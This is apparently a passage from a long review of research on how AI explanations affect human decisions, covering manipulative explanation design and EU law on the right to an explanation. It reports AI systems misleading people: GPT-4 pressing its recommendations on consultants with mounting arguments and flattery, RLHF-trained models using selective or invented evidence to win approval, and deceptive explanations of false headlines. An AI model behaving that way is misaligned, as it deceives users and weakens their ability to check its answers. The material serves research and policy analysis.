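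Cohen and colleagues use "error recovery" to mean finding the right answer despite a wrong suggestion from the AI. This requires more than rejecting the suggestion, because a student who turns down the AI's wrong answer and picks another wrong one has not recovered. The recovery rate therefore does not show how many of the AI's wrong answers students accepted, so it is not enough to calculate d′.

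The first version of the paper emphasized the low recovery rate, claiming that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors. A later revision, which dropped "Persuasion Paradox" from the title, reports that the differences in recovery were not statistically significant (p = .055) and that no addition to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy on the puzzles. The gap between 16 and 37 percent may still be real, since a study with groups of 20 can easily miss a true difference. But the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group, to give each one six right and four wrong AI answers. The text explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on this kind of puzzle. Students may have recovered less often with Claude's explanations partly because the puzzles Claude got wrong were harder.

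The result was different for legal questions. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six.

| Display | AI's right answers chosen | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
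| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the legal questions, students who read the language model's explanations more often used its right answers and recovered from its wrong ones. Greater willingness to accept the AI's answers cannot explain both results. These students also did better than the AI, which scored 60 percent. Nobody answered the legal questions without AI, so the experiment does not show how well the students would have done alone. The paper also reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy on these questions. These are different quantities, so at least one of the statistics was probably copied by mistake.

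Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem because the reader can compare the two directly, whereas the reader has to turn a description of shapes back into shapes. The prompt for the legal explanations may matter as much. It asked ChatGPT-5 to explain in a sentence or two how each of the four options related to the argument in the question, so students read something about the right option even when the AI had chosen a wrong one. This resembles a dual explanation more than a one-sided justification. But the expert explanations also covered the other options, and they helped less.

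The probabilities lost their advantage on the legal questions because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability for a wrong answer. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the task, the model, the explanations and the quality of the probabilities all changed between the experiments, so nobody can tell which change caused the different results.

### Medical students and fallible advice

In the experiments so far, the AI was wrong 40 or 50 percent of the time, which makes errors easy to study but is a higher error rate than most systems in use have. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a more accurate AI in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They asked 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital to choose the right drug from five for each of 15 patients. The advice came from GPT-4o, which got 73.4 percent of such questions right, while the students got 61.7 percent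 right in an earlier round without help.

Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs both before and after seeing the advice, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. "Accuracy" is the share of points on the right drug, so it also captures partial changes of mind. Half the students saw an explanation with the advice. Within each half, some students saw a single recommendation and others saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each.

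Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Since the advice was right about 73 percent of the time, the average effect was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points.

These students were better off with explanations overall, although Khanna and colleagues emphasise the harm. If neither effect changed in size, explanations would help on average as long as the AI was right more than about 44 percent of the time. That average is a weaker reason to use explanations where one kind of mistake does far more damage than another, as it may in medicine.

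A lower cut-off for accepting advice would also produce a gain on right advice and a loss on wrong advice. There is some evidence that the students became worse at telling the two apart, because explanations increased how much they changed their minds, and the increase was larger for wrong advice than for right advice. But right advice often names the drug a student already favoured, which leaves less room to move, so this comparison may exaggerate the problem. Explanations also made students more certain when the AI was wrong. Their certainty rose from 0.840 to 0.886, on a scale where 0.2 means an equal spread over the five drugs and 1 means everything on one drug.

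The study claims that students treated the explained advice as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. Khanna and colleagues calculated this from how much each student's estimates changed after seeing the advice. A student who put 30 percent on a drug before the AI recommended it and 85 percent afterwards has behaved as if the AI were right about 77 percent of the time. (The paper gives 85 percent for this example, which does not follow from its formula.) When the advice was right, students with explanations behaved as if the AI were right 88.2 percent of the time, compared with a true rate of about 73 percent. But explanations raised this implied figure by only 4.3 points on average, so most of the overestimate was present without them.

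Explanations of wrong advice lowered students' performance more when the advice came with probabilities (6.6 points) than when it was a single recommendation (3.1 points). Khanna and colleagues suggest that a figure such as 70 percent leaves students in doubt, and the explanation then persuades them that the AI is right. In the visual puzzles, by contrast, the recovery rate was highest when people saw probabilities, but those probabilities covered all eight options and came without an explanation.

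### Experienced readers and beginners

The loan officer knows more about lending than the applicant does, so might be better at catching a bad explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this kind of difference by having 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from images. The AI's help improved accuracy overall and narrowed the diagnostic gap between skin tones. When language models provided explanations, lay people did better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong, while experienced physicians benefited in both cases.

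*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia University news article on the study, reports the size of the effect on lay people. Of all the kinds of help tested, explanations from language models raised accuracy the most when the AI was right, by about 13 percent, and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, by about 21 percent. If both figures are percentage points measured from the same baseline, the AI would have to be right more than about 62 percent of the time for lay readers' accuracy to improve overall. The corresponding figure for the medical students was 44 percent, but this comparison is rough because the difference depends on the baseline as well as on the readers.

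Accounts of the physicians' results differ slightly. According to Xu and colleagues, experienced physicians benefited from explanations whether or not the AI was right. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a trade press article on the published version, reports that clinicians performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Both can be true if physicians did better with explained advice than with no AI, but better still with the prediction alone, in which case the explanation added nothing to the prediction. The article also notes that people often found vague or generic rationales more convincing than others, an effect a lender would not want in a notice to an applicant.

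In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead. An exploratory analysis by Khanna and colleagues complicates this. Their more competent but less certain students gained only 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice. Weaker students who were sure of themselves gained far more than they lost.

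The difference between knowledge and certainty may reconcile the two studies. A competent student who has put most of her points on the right drug, but isn't sure of it, has the most to lose from a fluent argument for another drug. An experienced physician may be both competent and sure. The visual puzzles offer some support for this explanation. When a student's first answer differed from the AI's, students at the lowest level of confidence switched to the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time, and those at the highest level 35.9 percent. But people are sometimes sure of wrong answers, so certainty can lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

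### Judgements with no answer key

Many real decisions have no agreed right answer, so nobody can calculate d′ for them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied one such decision in a field experiment with MIT Solve, a platform that supports social ventures. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries to a health competition should advance to the next round. They worked either without AI, with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with both the recommendation and a written rationale.

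Screeners with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, which rest on measurable facts, a rationale made no significant difference to whether screeners followed the recommendation. But when the criteria were subjective, and so depended on personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationale therefore had more influence when screeners had fewer facts to check it against.

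GPT-4's subjective judgements may have been sound, in which case the rationales led screeners to better decisions. But a rationale that increases agreement mainly on matters of opinion works more like an argument than like evidence. The effect was much the same for experts and community screeners. Experience did help the physicians in the skin study, perhaps because they could compare an explanation with the image.

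Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks. Screeners who engaged more with a recommendation to fail an entry on objective criteria overrode it more often, especially when it came with a rationale. The rationale may have given careful readers something to disagree with. But the researchers did not control who clicked more, so it is equally possible that people who already doubted the recommendation went looking for reasons to reject it.

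### When explanations helped

Explanations helped most when they let people check the answer itself. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) cites a survey by Fok and Weld, who looked for studies in which people and AI together did better than either alone. In most applications, adding explanations did not produce this result unless they helped people verify the answer. The highlighted maze paths in the previous section do help with this. The remarks on the legal questions help partly, since a student can check each one against the text of the argument. The loan officer's list of reasons helps only with finding mistakes in the applicant's file.

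It also helps if bad answers come with visibly bad explanations. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with help from an AI whose answers and explanations could both be wrong. Explanations improved their performance when the explanation was as good or as bad as the answer. They did worse when a right answer came with a largely incorrect explanation, as in the logic puzzles of Cabitza and colleagues. More troubling, explanations that described the X-ray correctly misled them into agreeing with wrong diagnoses.

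An explanation can warn readers about a wrong answer only if its quality falls when the answer is wrong. Khanna and colleagues assume in their model that GPT-4o writes equally convincing explanations for its right and wrong answers. To the extent that this is true, even careful readers cannot use an explanation's quality to tell right answers from wrong ones, and must check its content against something else. This is consistent with the trial by Teng and colleagues, in which misleading explanations harmed novices.

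Even a faithful explanation may not be enough for people to spot a wrong answer. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. The explanations showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but they did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy. The earlier example of a highlight on a hospital's name depends on a doctor noticing the fault at a glance. Some faults may be that obvious, but in this experiment clinicians either did not see that the highlighted feature was irrelevant or did not conclude that the diagnosis was unreliable.

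Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanations contained inconsistencies. Both give readers a reason to doubt an answer, however persuasive the text is.

In the skin study, both lay people and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

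## How a provider can use explanations to manipulate users

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly chose the explanations, and they gained nothing if people accepted a wrong answer. A provider also decides what its explanations contain, but it can benefit when users accept its answers. If a rejected loan applicant accepts the decision, the lender avoids a complaint, a second review and perhaps a finding that its model discriminates. A company that sells a chatbot gains when customers find its answers convincing enough to keep paying.

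In *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) list reasons companies may not want to explain their systems honestly. Explanations cost money to build and may bring in none, and an honest one can hurt a company's reputation or help its competitors. Chromik and colleagues doubt that a legal duty to explain would be enough. They compare the situation to cookie settings, which many ad-funded websites have made so tedious that visitors give up.

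Providers have some incentives to be honest. A lender loses business when an error in an applicant's record leads it to refuse a loan she would have repaid, so it has a reason to help her find the error. A company can also lose its users' trust by giving poor explanations, but only if users notice they are poor, and the experiments on missing reasoning steps and empty reasons suggest that many do not.

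### Dark patterns

Chromik and colleagues take five categories of dark pattern from earlier research on interface design and apply them to explanation displays. Obstruction makes it hard to get a useful explanation. A system might begin a partial list with "This recommendation is based on factors such as", which lets it leave out sensitive factors like family or relationship status without stating anything false. Interface interference uses design to favour the choice the provider prefers. A booking site could start a countdown on the price when a customer opens the explanation, to get her to close it and book. In a case of forced action, a shop could claim to have too little data to explain a recommendation until the customer places an order.

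The researchers imagined these examples, which show what a provider could do but not how often providers do it. Avoiding one of the paper's dark patterns can also lead to another. A list of several hundred factors would overwhelm readers, but a shorter list could give them a distorted picture of the system. The form of a display therefore doesn't determine whether it is a dark pattern, because a lender that wants to spare its readers excessive detail and one that wants to avoid complaints could send identical notices.

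The person deceived may also be an employee. Chromik and colleagues describe a system that rates an applicant's creditworthiness for a bank. To protect the bank's reputation, it shows the bank employee only reasons that nobody could contest. The employee would then repeat those reasons to the applicant in good faith, and probably more convincingly than someone who knew that others had been left out.

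### Explanations as advertising space

A provider can also make money directly from explanations. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) discusses charging people for explanations and selling the explanations as data, but it mainly proposes placing advertisements beside them. A job applicant rejected for not knowing the programming language Python would see an advertisement for a Python course. Advertisers would bid for the space in an automatic auction. For refused loans, the bidders might include bankruptcy lawyers and debt consolidation firms.

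Greene and colleagues argue that advertising might pay for explanations that would otherwise not exist. Few companies offer consumers explanations, they say, perhaps because nobody has found a way to earn money from them. But with advertising, a provider would earn more from some explanations than from others. To estimate the effect, the researchers trained a model on German credit records, generated explanations for 330 applicants, and scaled the results up to 75.5 million US credit card applications a year. They assumed that advertisers would pay ten times as much for four of the factors, such as housing and employment, as for the rest.

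| Lender's strategy | Simulated yearly revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Use whatever explanations the method produces | $4.5 million | |
| Prefer explanations that name an expensive factor | $9.4 million | +110% |
| Add an expensive factor even where it is unnecessary | $11.2 million | +151% |
| Refuse more applicants | $14.7 million | +229% |
| Refuse more applicants and add an expensive factor | $45.1 million | +907% |

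The tenfold rise in the last row comes to only about 60 cents per application, and it leaves out what the lender would lose by turning good customers away. The stricter model's refusal rate, calculated from the revenue figures, is about 66 percent instead of 12 percent. That is some 40 million more refusals. Each brings in about 84 cents of extra advertising revenue, and very few lenders would give up a reliable borrower for that amount.

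Preferring explanations with expensive factors is more plausible, because it costs the lender nothing and every explanation remains valid, but it adds only about seven cents per application. If the assumed prices are roughly right, a lender has more to gain from explanations that discourage complaints than from ones that attract advertisers.

### Choosing among true reasons

A provider can influence users without saying anything false, because one decision often has several defensible explanations and the provider can choose the one that suits it best.

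Greene and colleagues illustrate this with Sally, a job applicant whom a screening model has rejected. She would have got an interview if she had known Python, had three more years of experience, or held an MBA from a top business school. Learning Python would be by far the cheapest option for her. But if business schools pay the most for advertisements, the employer earns more by giving her missing MBA as the reason. That reason is as true as the others, but acting on it would take years and cost her a great deal of money. The employer might also have replaced the model by the time she graduated, and could reject her again.

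Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, designed an explanation system to defend a deliberately discriminatory model, to see whether selective explanations could protect it. The system could give most people a justification they could verify, as long as they could not compare their cases with other people's. When the researchers examined all the decisions together, the justifications often contradicted one another. However, honest explanations can also contradict one another if they have to be simple, and no obvious level of contradiction proved bad faith.

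Suppose a lender secretly refuses almost everyone from one postcode. It tells one applicant that she paid late and tells her neighbour, who has never paid late, that he uses too much of his credit limit. Both statements are true, and each applicant can confirm theirs from their own file. To discover the real reason, the first applicant would need to know that the lender had approved people elsewhere with the same late payments. She will never see those people's files, though a regulator could ask for them.

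### Leaving out what readers would object to

A provider can leave a factor out of an explanation because people would object to it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this on US law students who knew at least something about how judges decide on bail. The students first said which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. They agreed that it should ignore race and gender, and most often wanted it to consider whether the defendant had previously been in jail or missed court dates.

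The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but not those two parts of the defendant's record. In the main study, 41 students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of the model, and said whether they would trust it enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
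| An explanation with race, gender and the defendant's record | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with the record but not race or gender | 88% |

All three explanations were sets of rules that imitated the model with 97 to 99 percent fidelity, so a fidelity check would not have caught the misleading ones. The misleading explanations could leave out race and gender because other facts about a defendant partly reveal both.

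With only about ten students per group, the percentages are imprecise. Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the last explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, a ratio consistent with 8 of 9 students trusting it compared with 1 of 11. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 70 and 88 percent could easily be. The study therefore gives good evidence that hiding race and gender increased trust, but not that adding the factors students wanted to see increased it further.

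The students were also judging from a description of the whole model, and they had read a warning that the explanations did not show what caused its decisions. Their comments suggest that most looked for race and gender, and trusted the model if they found neither. That check is sensible if the list of factors is complete, but it fails when the provider knows what readers will look for and can remove it from the list.

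Six other students could question the model through an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that leaving out information misleads users most effectively when the provider alone decides what the explanation covers. Researchers have also found ways to make explanation tools give harmless-looking reasons for a biased model's decisions.

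### Inventing reasons

The most dishonest way to manipulate users with explanations is to make up a reason. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied this with news headlines in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, collecting 20 judgements from each of 589 people. Some people saw only an AI system's wrong label of true or false for a headline, while others also read an explanation that a language model had written to support the wrong label.

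The deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones significantly more than the wrong labels alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations, perhaps because a writer who ignores the facts can choose whatever details make the best case.

People found explanations less credible when the reasoning was logically invalid, and Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching logic would help people resist deception. It would help when the reasoning is invalid, but not when valid reasoning starts from a false claim. For example, an explanation might say that a photograph of a flood dates from 2012, so it cannot show this year's flood. If the date is invented, the reasoning is still valid, and readers trained in logic are no more likely than anyone else to notice the deception without looking up the photograph.

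A lender that invents an explanation takes a greater risk than someone spreading false news, because an applicant knows her own history. If a notice cites a bankruptcy that never happened, she will probably complain. The lender would be safer inventing something she can't check, such as how her income compares with that of other applicants.

### How much wording alone can do

A provider might instead keep the content of an explanation and make its wording more persuasive. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), Fan, Zhang and Yuan asked 205 people to rate how much they trusted AI answers to 40 test questions, 30 of which the AI got wrong. The researchers instructed a language model to write explanations for the answers, varying the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout. They call the explanations of wrong answers "adversarial" because an attacker could use them to protect an error.

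The paper's main claim is that people trusted the adversarial explanations almost as much as the honest ones. This is true of the roughly 65 percent of ratings that people said they based on the explanation, where trust averaged 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. But someone who recognized that an explanation was misleading may well have said she relied on her own knowledge, which would remove her rating from this group. Among ratings that people said they based on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. In a regression on all the ratings, the difference was about 0.37 points.

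Trust in wrong answers also depended on how easily people could judge the question. On easy questions, trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The same happened in medicine and business, but in mathematics, history and law they trusted wrong answers much less than right ones.

The most effective explanations cited sources and statistics in a neutral tone, as an expert might. They generally did better than explanations that flattered or sympathised with the reader. But the adversarial explanations always accompanied wrong answers and the honest ones right answers, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the answer.

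Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, kept the AI's answers the same and changed the explanation. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive wording would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately.

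Neither prediction held. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but more persuasive wording did not increase this further, and the effect seemed to fade with the extreme style. People also took longest to decide when they read the extreme style, possibly because the exaggerated language made them suspicious.

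The neutral explanations, however, seem to have made people worse at telling the AI's good predictions from its bad ones. An exploratory analysis found that much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. Marusich and colleagues also told people after every decision whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to learn when to ignore the AI. A loan applicant who receives one letter doesn't get that chance.

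The two studies suggest that a provider gains little by making an explanation sound more insistent. In the bail study, changing which factors the explanation mentioned had a far larger effect. The tasks and measures differ too much for a strict comparison, but a lender that wanted to mislead applicants would probably do best to choose the explanation's contents carefully and present them in a calm, neutral tone.

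### When a user pushes back

Unlike a printed notice, a chatbot can respond to a reader's doubts. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick among others, studied what happens when professionals question a chatbot's advice. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article from MIT's business school. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers.

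When the consultants asked questions or objected, GPT-4 tended to defend its original recommendation, at first with more statistics and supporting detail. If they persisted, it added apologies, compliments and promises of openness, but kept the same conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, which is probably the number who took part, with 72 of them challenging the model.

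The study shows that asking a chatbot to justify itself can be a poor way of checking it, because the chatbot may respond to each question by arguing further for its answer. The study is weaker evidence that the chatbot manipulated anyone. Walsh doesn't report how often GPT-4 defended a wrong recommendation or how often the consultants then accepted it. Those figures matter because an adviser who is right should also defend her advice. GPT-4 is several generations old, and other models may respond to challenges differently, for example by giving in too easily.

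One of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, says that systems such as GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness". The conversations alone show how the model responded, but not whether its developers wanted it to respond that way.

### Persuasion that nobody planned

A model can become more persuasive about wrong answers without anyone intending it. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they rate highly. If the raters can't always tell when an answer is wrong, the training rewards wrong answers that look right.

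*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which people had only a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions or solutions to programming problems. After training on human approval, the model was better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. Judges approved wrong answers at a rate 24.1 percent higher for the reading questions and 18.3 percent higher for the programs. On the reading questions, the trained model sometimes supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

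The developers in this case wanted correct answers but used approval as a substitute. The same could happen to a lender that tested several versions of its refusal notice and kept the one that drew the fewest complaints. Lipton saw this danger in adjusting explanations until people like them.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion is not wrong in itself, so an explanation isn't manipulative just because it is meant to influence someone. A doctor might choose the explanation most likely to persuade a patient to take a medicine she needs, and a lender might list first the reason an applicant can most easily act on.

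An explanation can also manipulate users without being false. Sally's employer tells her nothing untrue when it recommends the MBA, but it uses her trust in the explanation to steer her towards an advertiser. A more useful test than falsehood is whether the explanation would still have its effect if readers knew how the provider had chosen it. The lender's explanation would be just as useful to the loan applicant if they knew the lender had put the most easily corrected reason first. But Sally would probably ignore the advice about the MBA if she knew her employer had chosen it for the advertising revenue.

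The test also works for unplanned effects, though it is then better evidence about the display than about anyone's guilt. Applicants would read their notice more warily if they learned that the lender had chosen it because it drew the fewest complaints. Before comparing notices, the lender may have been merely careless. But if it discovers that the chosen notice reduces complaints by hiding the grounds for them, and keeps using it, it is manipulating applicants.

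### What Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

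An invented reason for refusing a loan could meet all these conditions. If the lender conceals that its model discriminates, and the applicant therefore doesn't appeal and loses the home she was about to buy, the deception is deliberate and the harm is serious. Sally's case is less certain. She might spend a large sum on a degree she didn't need, but the employer could answer that everything it told her was true. A court would have to decide whether choosing which reason to give her based on advertising revenue was a manipulative technique. The countdown on the booking site would probably fall outside the ban, since a hurried hotel booking seldom causes significant harm.

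The Act is hardest to apply to unplanned persuasion. Its preamble says that a provider need not have intended to cause significant harm, and the article covers effects as well as aims. But the article uses the word "purposefully" to describe the technique, so a developer that trained its model on human approval could argue that it never chose a manipulative one. The preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

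Greene and colleagues note that another European law, the Digital Services Act, bans dark patterns and requires platforms to explain why a user saw a targeted advertisement. Its ban is broader because it does not depend on significant harm. However, the ban applies to online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, so it would not normally cover a lender's own refusal page.

Under the AI Act, someone would also have to show that the explanation changed what the applicant decided. She sees only one notice, not the alternatives, so the best evidence would usually be in the lender's own records, such as rejected drafts and the results of any test that compared drafts by the number of complaints.

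## Explanations owed to people affected by automated decisions

Whether a notice gives a refused applicant enough information depends on the grounds on which they are entitled to contest the decision. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski as saying that someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, while someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the decision-maker used.

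| Ground for objecting | What the applicant needs to know | Whether a notice can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's data about her are wrong | The figures the lender used | Yes, if it gives the figures as well as the names of the factors |
| The lender used a factor it should not have used | Every factor that went into the decision | Only if the list is complete, which she can't check |
| The model treats people like her worse than others | How the lender decided other people's cases | No, because the notice covers only her case |
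| The lender skipped a required step, such as human review | Who or what made the decision, and how | Only if the lender reports its own breach |

A notice explaining a lender's decision is most useful to an applicant for challenging mistakes in her file. To challenge the decision on other grounds, she depends on someone who can examine the lender's system.

BEUC wants explanations to cover, among other things, the purpose of the system, the personal data and other inputs, and how the company got from these to the result. It also argues that an explanation should enable people to spot breaches of the law, such as biased data or a model that nobody properly validated. That seems too much to expect when the explanation comes from the company that committed the breach, since few lenders would tell a customer that they had skipped validation.

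### The €10 phone contract

The leading European case shows how hard it can be to get even a basic explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by a specialist company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary by legal scholars. What the company told her about her credit therefore did not explain the refusal, and the profiling must have worked differently from how the company described it to her.

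After CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, an Austrian court ruled in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company broke the law by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't.

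She won but still did not get the explanation. When she tried to have the decision enforced, the administrative court in Vienna was unsure what the company had to hand over, so it asked the EU's Court of Justice. The request is dated 11 February 2022, and the Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, just over three years later (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025).

The Court held that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's personal data in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used and how. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* traces this requirement to the purpose of the right to an explanation, which is to help people exercise their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR. That article lets a person give her point of view on a fully automated decision and contest it, and she can do neither effectively without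 knowing how the company reached the decision.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

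### True to the profiling and clear to the reader

The ruling requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. The words "actually applied" mean that a company can't just give a plausible account of how credit assessment generally works. BEUC points to a paragraph where the Court asks for the procedure behind the result of the "actual" profiling. A company also can't satisfy the Court by publishing its formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough for the person to use.

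These demands conflict, since shortening an explanation usually makes it less exact. The Court suggests a form that can meet both: telling the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender writes, "You were using 80 percent of your credit limit. At 30 percent, we would have approved the loan." This is easy to follow, and anyone with access to the model can test it by changing that one figure and rerunning it. The press release says only that such information "could in particular be appropriate", so a company may choose another form.

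A counterfactual alone would not be enough. If the model also used the applicant's postcode, a notice that mentioned only credit use would not tell her about part of the data behind the decision. The ruling therefore limits the selective use of true reasons, at least in theory. It is less clear what it requires when factors matter only in combination, because a faithful account of how the data were used may be hard to keep short.

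The faithfulness requirement is also hard for the affected person to enforce. CK had reason to be suspicious because she was refused despite a good score. If the company had falsely told her that her score was poor and given plausible reasons, she might have believed it. The trade secrets procedure would not have helped, because it starts when a company claims secrecy, and a company that sends a false explanation has no need to. Data protection authorities can investigate on their own initiative, but they need some reason to pick a case.

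According to the scholars' commentary, consumers in most EU countries can already see which data their credit report contains, but credit agencies have refused to disclose how much each item counts. Even after the ruling, consumers are not entitled to get protected information directly. The commentary calls disclosure to an authority a "first step".

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer looks at the model's estimate and makes a real decision of her own, the applicant may not be covered. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader because it covers any decision an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final choice.

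According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects on her or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation, so a bank could not refer her to the company that built its model. The right covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from a leasing trade association, confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

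Article 86 requires less detail than the Court of Justice does. It does not mention which personal data the organisation used or what would have changed the result. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. For this reason, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questions how much the article adds for people the GDPR already protects, though it argues that the article can still be useful. BEUC wants authorities to interpret Article 86 in line with the Court's ruling on "meaningful information". The argument is reasonable because the two provisions share a purpose and some wording, but BEUC campaigned for the article.

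Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet depends on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law the EU adopted in July 2026 to simplify the AI Act. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus does not amend it or give it a new date. On paper, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

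In practice, the Omnibus delays Article 86. The article covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, explains that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so provisions such as Article 86 may apply but "do not yet have practical effect". The slides describe the Commission's proposal, which had a more flexible timetable than the final law, but the reasoning still holds because the final law postpones the same sections. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit assessment, but she would have to persuade a court that the list has effect without Article 6, which relies on it.

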